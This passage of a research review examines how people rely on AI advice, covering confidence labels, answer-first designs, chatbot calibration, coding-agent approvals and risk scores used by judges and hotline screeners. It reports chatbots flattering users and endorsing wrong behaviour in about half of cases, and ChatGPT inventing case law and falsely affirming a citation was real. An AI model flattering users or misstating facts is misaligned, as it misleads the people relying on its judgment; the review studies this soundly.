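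A misleading score can do more harm than no score. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answers. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label was high for right advice or low for wrong advice. On seven it was the reverse, and on the other five it was medium.

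Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the confidence label matched whether the advice was correct, but by only two points when the label was misleading. They tended to follow wrong advice labelled high-confidence and to reject correct advice labelled low-confidence.

The experiment is good evidence that people act on confidence labels. It is weaker evidence about calibration in the usual sense, because answers with a calibrated score of 80 per cent are wrong one time in five, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated. They had no group without labels, so they could not measure whether labels helped on balance. Because everyone saw the same label on a given puzzle, differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

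Participants rated advice with high confidence as more useful than advice with low confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence label was accurate made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09). A company that sells decision tools and wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to inflate its confidence scores.

### Making people think before they see the advice

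Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. In medicine, checklists and diagnostic time-outs are used to interrupt such quick judgments, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues adapted it to AI advice.

In one experiment, 199 people were shown pictures of meals and asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to request the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it.

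| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people with AI still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without it. Forcing also raised overall accuracy by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point improvement on those meals would by itself have added almost five points to the total. The smaller gain implies that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five points on the meals the AI got right.

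Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to like and trust most the designs with which they handled the AI's mistakes worst. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing significantly improved accuracy on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their accuracy rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while that of the others went from 3 to 6 per cent. If a bank let officers switch off such a feature, those who needed it most might be the first to do so.

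*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the answer-first approach with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Participants read 12 descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded a choice before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations matched an expert panel's answers. The other half contained a plausible mistake, such as treating a quiet pupil as uninterested despite the pupil's careful notes.

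When the recommendation was misleading, participants who judged first answered correctly 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for those who saw the AI first. Those who judged first copied the misleading advice completely in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for the others. When the recommendation was good, the two groups did about equally well, with 65.2 and 66.2 per cent of answers correct, respectively. However, the uncertainty is wide enough that judging first could have lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points in these cases, so Yan does not conclude that the method has no drawback.

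The benefit of judging first depends on how often the advice is bad. When half of the recommendations were misleading, judging first improved results by almost eight points overall. If only one in ten were misleading and people behaved the same way, the improvement would fall below one point, which might not justify the extra time. A bank would therefore benefit most from using the method in the types of case where it knows the model is weak.

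The experiment cannot isolate the reason for the benefit, because the groups differed in more than the order of events. For example, those who saw the AI first were also prompted to reread the case before giving their final answer. The protection also carries a risk in other settings. The dermatologists who rated skin lesions before seeing the AI's ratings seldom gave up their own wrong answers, although trainee teachers may be more willing than experienced specialists to change their minds.

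### What 106 experiments show together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The average shortfall was a modest 0.23 standard deviations (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

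Results differed greatly by type of task. Human-AI combinations fell short in decision tasks, such as diagnosing patients and forecasting demand, and did considerably better at creating content, such as text and images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines human insight with routine work that AI does well, so the two can divide the labour. In most decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI answer the same question and the person picks one of the answers.

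People and AI together also did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. A person who is better at a task is probably also better at noticing when the AI gets it wrong. A person who is worse at it but has the final say will often overturn good advice, like the officer who overrode ten recommendations at random. AI has improved greatly since these experiments, so if the pattern still holds, people and AI together should now do worse than the AI alone more often in decision tasks where people keep the final say.

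Neither explanations nor confidence scores accounted for the differences between results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that participants had too little chance to learn, so they recorded how each of the 74 studies behind the pooled results was run. A typical study had one session of 30 cases, offered no practice, and did not tell participants the right answer after each case. Only ten studies gave this outcome feedback in any condition.

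| Experimental conditions | Results | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Positive values mean synergy. Feedback made a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations when people had explanations, but no clear difference when they had none. Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people learn how useful an explanation is. An officer who repeatedly sees a recent job change among the model's reasons, and later learns that most of these customers repaid, can start to discount that reason. Without feedback, the officer may continue to find it convincing.

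However, the evidence for this is weak. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. More seriously, the analysis compares different studies, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback. The studies with feedback may also have had more suitable tasks, or an AI closer to human accuracy.

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants received feedback after every answer. Those who saw explanations achieved synergy, but those who saw only confidence scores did just as well, so the explanations were not the cause. The close match between human and AI accuracy is a more likely cause. A comparison between studies could wrongly credit this result to the combination of explanations and feedback. Feedback was not enough in the income experiment, where participants learned the right answer every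 time and still did not outperform the AI. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That makes some alternative accounts of the results less likely, but it cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded.

Economic experiments give more direct evidence that feedback changes how much people rely on AI. Irlenbusch cites work by Dargnies and colleagues on managers who overestimated their own ability to choose good employees. Explaining how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not make them accept it more, but feedback on their own mistakes led them to delegate more decisions to it. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf also found that feedback on performance increased reliance, though it rarely removed the wish to stay in control. However, people can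 rely more on an algorithm without learning which of its recommendations to reject.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

Laboratory participants can learn the right answer within seconds. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a customer repays, and by then the bank may have replaced the model. The officer never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Feedback can mislead loan officers because a bank sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it grants. Suppose a model recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 applicants and the officers always agree. Of the 800 applicants who get loans, 40 default. Of the 200 who are refused, 80 would have repaid. The bank's records show the 40 defaults but not the 80 wrongful refusals. Officers who learn from these records will conclude that the model is too lenient, although it wrongly refuses twice as many people as it wrongly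 accepts.

Employers have the same problem, because they don't see how the candidates they rejected would have performed. Welfare offices can't easily tell a claimant who was wrongly refused and didn't appeal from one who was rightly refused. Doctors usually learn more, but news of a missed cancer may reach another hospital, long after the radiologist has forgotten the image.

Prompt feedback can also be hard to learn from. Some sensible loans end in default, so a single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. Learning is even harder for rare types of case. A typical laboratory session has 30 cases. If one applicant in 20 has recently changed jobs, an officer has to process about 600 files to see that many such applicants. Berger and colleagues accept that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning.

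Organisations can create some of the missing feedback. A bank could train loan officers on old files and reveal the outcome immediately after each decision, but it knows the outcomes only for applicants it accepted. To learn about the others, it could lend to a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse, and accept some bad debts. A hospital could not ethically withhold treatment to test a diagnosis, but it could ask independent specialists to review a sample of cases the AI had cleared. This is quicker than waiting for symptoms, although the specialists may miss the same signs as the AI.

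Researchers know little about whether such training would improve real decisions. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers in their survey. A bank with enough officers could randomly assign them to training with explanations, feedback, both or neither, then compare how well the groups spot the model's mistakes in new files.

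## Experiments and usage records from chatbots and AI agents

A credit model gives a loan officer a score and perhaps a list of factors. If the officer asks a chatbot whether to lend to someone who has just changed jobs, the answer is usually several paragraphs of fluent prose, with no figure for how likely it is to be right. The chatbot writes both the recommendation and the argument for it, so a wrong answer can come with a persuasive case. The answer may also depend on what the officer seems to want to hear. An AI agent, which acts towards a user's goals with some autonomy, could send the refusal letter itself, so the officer has to decide what the agent may do as well as whether its advice is right.

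### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities can serve as a confidence score, but chatbots do not normally display them, so users have to judge the answer from its text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that language models' answers and explanations did not convey most of what the models' own probabilities revealed about their mistakes. Participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. When the researchers compared a randomly chosen right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, the model's own probability was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The participants' estimates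 were higher for the right answer only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were right more often than they were. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the two models that answered them were right only 55 and 50 per cent of the time, and people used to better answers could reasonably have expected more. This does not affect the finding that participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, which does not depend on how many answers were right overall.

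In a second experiment, participants saw model answers with a long explanation, a short one or none, worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. They trusted "I am not sure" answers much less. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the probability the model gave its answer. In those cases, participants' confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

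However, the participants' own answers were no more accurate than the model's. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one, whereas a loan officer who doubted a model's answer could call the applicant's employer.

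The models in these experiments, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently. Readers' habit of taking length as a sign of accuracy is less likely to have changed. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may exploit this habit, since developers adjust models to produce answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

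### Why people trust a chatbot that agrees with them

People also like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in 11 language models using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases.

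Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

After the live conversation, participants who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Participants still rated the sycophantic chatbots 6 to 9 per cent higher for capability and honesty, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use them again.

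These experiments compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap may therefore be due as much to criticism making people doubt themselves as to flattery making them more certain. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so the chatbot may have been right to reassure some people. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm, because a large group of outsiders had already judged them. All three experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, and none tracked whether they later apologised.

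The extra trust fails the causal test for warranted trust, because it came from the chatbot's agreement and not from the quality of its judgment. Developers who train models on user ratings may also reward agreement. Suppose 100 people each ask two chatbots about a quarrel, and 50 of them were in the wrong. One chatbot tells everyone they were right, and the other judges every case correctly. If 80 per cent approve of an answer that supports them and 60 per cent approve of one that criticises them, the flattering chatbot gets 80 approvals and the accurate one gets 70. Training on these ratings would favour the flattering chatbot, even though it misjudged half the cases.

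Ratings are more useful when people can check the result, as when a programmer runs the code a chatbot has written. But users have difficulty noticing flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

### Distrusting the source but following the advice

People who say they trust AI less than a human adviser may still be influenced by it about as much, as in the preprint on moral advice that Everett and colleagues cite. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result in one of the experiments on imagined quarrels. All 801 participants read replies written by AI, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written the reply. Participants who believed the reply came from AI rated its author about half a point lower for capability and a full point lower for integrity. But the supposed author made no significant difference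 to how far the reply changed participants' view of the quarrel or their willingness to make amends.

A large difference in influence would probably have shown up in a sample of this size, though the influence may not have been exactly equal. One possible explanation is that people think about the source when asked about trust, but about the argument when they read a persuasive reply. If so, a survey could find widespread distrust of chatbots among people whose decisions chatbots regularly change.

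People may also misjudge how much they rely on AI. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) studied 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university, who gave a first and then a final answer to reasoning questions. One group consulted ChatGPT between the two answers and, when its advice was wrong, accepted it 62.4 per cent of the time. Another group also did a short reflection exercise after consulting ChatGPT, and accepted wrong advice 39.7 per cent of the time. Students in this group also estimated their own reliance more accurately.

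ChatGPT's advice was about equally accurate in both groups, so better advice cannot explain the difference. Both groups had committed to an answer before consulting ChatGPT, and still accepted a lot of wrong advice. But the experiment lasted only one session, and students who saw the same exercise every day might soon click through it without thinking.

### Quiz teams with AI players

Delegation means letting a system act before anyone has seen what it will do. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied delegation separately from the decision to accept an answer after seeing it. They organised quiz matches for 23 experienced players in nine teams, and each team also had two AI players.

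In one part of the game, the AI players could buzz in and answer without asking anyone. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question, so teams could mute an AI player they distrusted. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI players on. But 73 per cent of the muting decisions came after the best moment. When teams muted too early, they were early by an average of almost ten questions in a game of 20, and lost whatever the AI player would have contributed.

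In the other part, each team gave its own answer, saw both AI players' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' own answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have given 77.6 per cent. Most experiments on decisions have failed to find such synergy.

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9 per cent of opportunities to benefit from AI and that AI misled them 1.7 per cent of the time. Both figures come from this second part of the game, so they do not measure delegation, and neither is a share of all questions. The first is how often a team kept a wrong answer when at least one AI player had supplied the right one. The second is how often a team with a right answer gave it up for a wrong one.

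| Team's first answer | Situation | Error | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All cases where an AI player had the right answer | Kept the wrong answer | 3.9% |
| Wrong | Team was unsure | Kept the wrong answer | 1.1% |
| Wrong | Team was confident | Kept the wrong answer | 16.9% |
| Wrong | One AI player was right, the other agreed with the team | Kept the wrong answer | 64.5% |
| Right | All cases | Switched to a wrong answer | 1.7% |
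| Right | Neither AI player agreed with the team | Switched to a wrong answer | 12.9% |

The averages are low mainly because many of the decisions were easy. In about half of all cases the team had no answer of its own, or little confidence in the one it had, and had almost nothing to lose by taking the AI's. Errors were much more common when a team had a firm opinion or when an AI player supported its mistake, although the 64.5 per cent figure is based on only a few cases. Under the formal definition, a team did not miss an opportunity if it replaced its own wrong answer with a wrong AI answer, even if the other AI player was right.

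The quiz players made far better use of correct advice than the dermatologists who rated skin lesions, probably because people often recognise a quiz answer they could not recall, whereas a malignancy rating gives a dermatologist nothing to recognise. The players still relied on superficial signs. They tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, although these were much weaker signs of a correct answer than whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question. Gor and colleagues also used questions designed to exploit the different weaknesses of people and AI, which gave the teams unusually good opportunities for synergy.

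### Approving what an agent does

Records of everyday use come mostly from programmers, because software development accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's developer interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A coding agent writes and changes programs, and may ask permission before it runs a command. The programmer approves or refuses each request, often dozens of times a day.

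Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for a whole task, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic makes Claude Code and published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

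The company also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid participants. Each session included one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request, and only 143 participants, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session but about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. Participants were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. That does not easily explain the decline, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

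Experienced users give the agent Claude Code more freedom. The Decoder reports that new users let it work without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5 per cent of the agent's turns to 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step, but intervening when something goes wrong.

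This is plausible, but the same figures could arise even if nobody changed their habits. If 20 of 100 new users let the agent run freely from the start, and 50 of the other 80 later stopped using it, those 20 would make up 40 per cent of the remaining users. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. Users gave corrections or missing technical context in 32 per cent of interruptions, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent users already had enough help to continue alone.

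Approval may have little to do with trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, long enough for approval to become automatic.

Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes do not necessarily check its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the others, 67 per cent said the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code does not replace checking the actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password file without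 leaving any trace in the finished program.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The survey relies on what developers remember and admit, and its volunteers do not represent the profession.

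### What usage records cannot show

Two users with the same approval rate can differ greatly in judgment, like the loan officers who each overrode a model ten times. We cannot tell from a 97 per cent approval rate whether people are relying on an agent appropriately without also knowing how often its actions were right. If none of the requests were harmful, a user could approve them all without reading them and make no mistakes.

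*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes collecting other evidence, such as how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and how good their reviews are in a sample of cases. Organisations can also insert proposals with serious errors, block them from taking effect, and record whether reviewers notice. If approvals are a formality, as when bank officers approve an agent's refusal letters in two seconds each, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the organisation's policy states.

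Counts of known failures include only mistakes that somebody noticed. Court filings with invented citations are the best-known example. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case, lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide involving AI-invented material.

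These cases show that some professionals file AI output without checking it, even when they could find the error in minutes by searching a legal database. They don't show how common this is. The number of cases could rise because lawyers are becoming more careless, because more of them use chatbots, or because judges and opponents now look for false citations. If AI-assisted filings grew tenfold while the share with invented citations that the lawyer missed halved, there would still be five times as many such filings.

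The same problem affects wider collections, such as the 695 incidents with AI agents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts into types of failure. These collections can show how people and agents go wrong together, but they don't record the tasks that went well. A court could estimate how often lawyers rely on invented cases by checking every citation in a random sample of filings and asking the lawyers which filings they had prepared with AI.

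## Field studies of decision tools in courts, welfare, hiring and medicine

Many decisions about people cannot be checked afterwards. A judge who jails a defendant until trial cannot find out whether that person would have missed a hearing, and a bank that refuses a loan cannot find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers who study real decisions have to work around these missing outcomes before they can say whether anyone relied on a tool appropriately.

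### Outcomes that exist for only some cases

In American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until the trial. The judge can accept a promise to return or demand a cash deposit, and defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. Many courts give judges a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new offence.

If arrests of released defendants fall after a court introduces a risk score, judges may have become better at recognising risky defendants, or they may simply be releasing fewer people. The arrest figures cannot show which explanation is right, because they leave out defendants who stayed in jail but would not have been arrested again if released.

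In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) solve the problem by choosing at random which cases come with a score. A judge can mistakenly release someone who is then arrested, or demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The court can see only the first kind of mistake. Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, so about the same number in each would stay out of trouble if released. If one group has more trouble-free releases, it therefore has about that many fewer unnecessary demands for cash bail.

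| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge without score | Judge with score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Released, new arrest | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Cash bail, would have stayed out of trouble | unknown | unknown | −30 |
| Cash bail, would have had a new arrest | unknown | unknown | +10 |

Nobody knows how many unnecessary cash demands the judge made in either group, but the judge made 30 fewer with the score. With the ten fewer releases that led to an arrest, this makes 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases.

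The method assumes that defendants do not know whether the judge saw a score, because knowing might change their behaviour. It also assumes that a score in one case does not influence the judge's decision in the next. Because no court let the algorithm decide alone, the researchers can only calculate upper and lower limits for how it would have compared with the judge.

When nobody has run an experiment, researchers can sometimes use a natural one. If judges take cases by rota, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, a judge who releases 80 per cent sees 10 per cent of them get into trouble, and a judge who releases 90 per cent sees 11 per cent. The trend suggests that about 12 per cent would get into trouble if an algorithm released everybody with a low score. This assumes that the trend continues beyond the judges in the data.

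### Judges who override a risk score

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases.

Seeing the tool's recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, though the judge still disagreed in roughly three cases out of ten. But in 1,891 first-arrest cases, the recommendations did not significantly change the overall rate of mistakes or the rate of either kind of mistake.

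Following the tool every time would probably have made matters worse, because it would have demanded cash unnecessarily from many more defendants. The judge's decisions were clearly better if one considers an unnecessary cash demand at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to an arrest. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried an open language model, Llama 3, which was harsher than the judge too. It received only the facts that go into the Public Safety Assessment, so its result is weak evidence of how a newer model with the whole case file would perform. The results are provisional because they cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial.

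Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a less favourable conclusion about judges. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large US mid-Atlantic city, where the court assigned judges almost at random. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

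A judge may override a tool because they accept more risk, not because they have misjudged the defendant. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed a hearing or been arrested again if the court had released the 83 per cent with the lowest scores. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, compared with the algorithm's. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

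Those six or so judges were much like their colleagues in age, politics and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. The difference apparently lay in how they used information that the tool did not have.

To test whether judges benefit from information the original tool lacks, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from only the facts available to that tool. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The other judges did worse than the algorithm, which suggests that the additional information misled them.

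The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and gave too little to warnings in the court officers' reports, which predict more. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay, and made more use of conditions such as counselling or treatment.

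The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify most of the better judges reliably, which makes it hard to let only those judges override the tool. The estimated share of better judges in the whole group is still informative. Teaching all judges which facts matter would not require identifying the better ones, but the study did not test such training.

The researchers compared the algorithm with judges in different ways in the two courts, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Suppose a tool ranks 100 defendants perfectly by risk and recommends cash bail for the riskiest 40, although only 25 would get into trouble if released. Under the Dane County method, the tool makes 15 mistakes. The other method ignores the tool's threshold and compares rankings at the judge's own release rate, so no judge could beat the tool. A court might therefore need to change a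 tool's threshold before asking judges to follow the tool more often.

### Who takes the blame for a mistake

A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the judge new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows this using a policy change in Kentucky. Before June 2011, judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. From then on, the state calculated risk in the same way but also recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk.

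Decisions not to demand money rose by about 50 per cent for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. Part of this increase arose because the new policy also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases, and adjusted for the rest. After this adjustment, the recommendation alone raised decisions not to demand money by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants just below the high-risk threshold. It should have had no effect if judges cared only about the prediction. If judges had previously spared 50 of every 100 such defendants from paying, they would now spare 65 to 70.

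As a further check, Albright looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could learn almost nothing new about them from a risk score, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less risky for judges, because a judge who releases someone on official advice can share the blame if that person commits a crime. This fits the experiment in which mock jurors judged doctors less harshly for following an AI's recommendation of standard care. But the Kentucky data do not show why judges acted as they did. Some may have taken the recommendation as what the state now considered normal, or welcomed a quick answer in a decision that takes only minutes.

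Elections also change the consequences of mistakes for judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of missed hearings and new arrests changed little, so public scrutiny did not make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

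The selective-outcomes problem helps to explain this behaviour. Voters can read about a released defendant who commits a robbery, but nobody can report that a detained defendant would have committed no crime if released. A judge who wants to be re-elected therefore has more to fear from leniency than from harshness, whatever the defendant's risk score. The same judge could follow an algorithm more just before an election and less afterwards without having changed their opinion of it.

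### Call screeners and a faulty score

Laboratory experiments with planted errors suggest that professionals often miss an AI's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study whether this also happens in real decisions about children.

Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

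The county later discovered that the system had sometimes filled in zeros where it should have used a family's records. The researchers recalculated the scores and found that most of those the workers had seen were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

| Score the worker saw | How it compared with the recalculated score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory investigation | All cases with this label | 66% |
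| Mandatory investigation | Label was wrong | 57% |
| 11 to 15 | Should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | Correct, or should have been lower | About 30% |

The hotline workers investigated cases with misleadingly low scores about twice as often as cases where the same displayed score was correct, which they would not have done if they had followed the score blindly. Their suspicions were often justified. Social workers who visited the families with misleadingly low scores opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families with scores of 11 to 15.

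The workers caught omission errors, the kind that radiologists missed in the laboratory when an AI failed to mark a cancer. They were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of cases in which the mandatory label was wrong, and outside the highest range they showed little sign of noticing exaggerated scores. This matters because needless investigations can distress families.

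Workers could have produced these results without noticing the fault, because anyone who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would also have investigated many of the cases the system had underrated. Workers investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen. But they did not ignore the tool altogether. After its introduction, they investigated 71 per cent of such cases, up from 58 per cent, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at around 45 per cent.

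De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they had learned the job before the tool existed, had heard the call, and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. In experiments where researchers plant errors in an AI's advice, participants usually see only the image or written case that the AI has assessed, so they have less information to check its advice against.

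Irlenbusch cites work by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which people also improved loan decisions by correcting an algorithm's bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information and could question the advice. But information does not guarantee good overrides. The mid-Atlantic judges had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly.

Judges have followed some mistakes in older decision aids and discounted others. Albright describes work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) on sentencing guidelines, in which officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence and the mistakes changed the sentences judges imposed. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that for violent offences in Maryland, judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high.

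### Recruiters with and without a recommendation

Recruiters also see outcomes only for the applicants they select. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) dealt with this in *Augment or automate?* by randomly assigning applications to different screening methods. They worked with Lead for Ghana, a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools.

*Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial in which applicants answered six open questions. Each answer received a score from 1 to 6, and applicants who averaged at least 3 went on to an in-depth interview. Assessors alone scored some applications, and GPT-4 alone scored others. For the rest, an assessor gave a score, saw GPT-4's score with or without its reasons, and could then revise their own.

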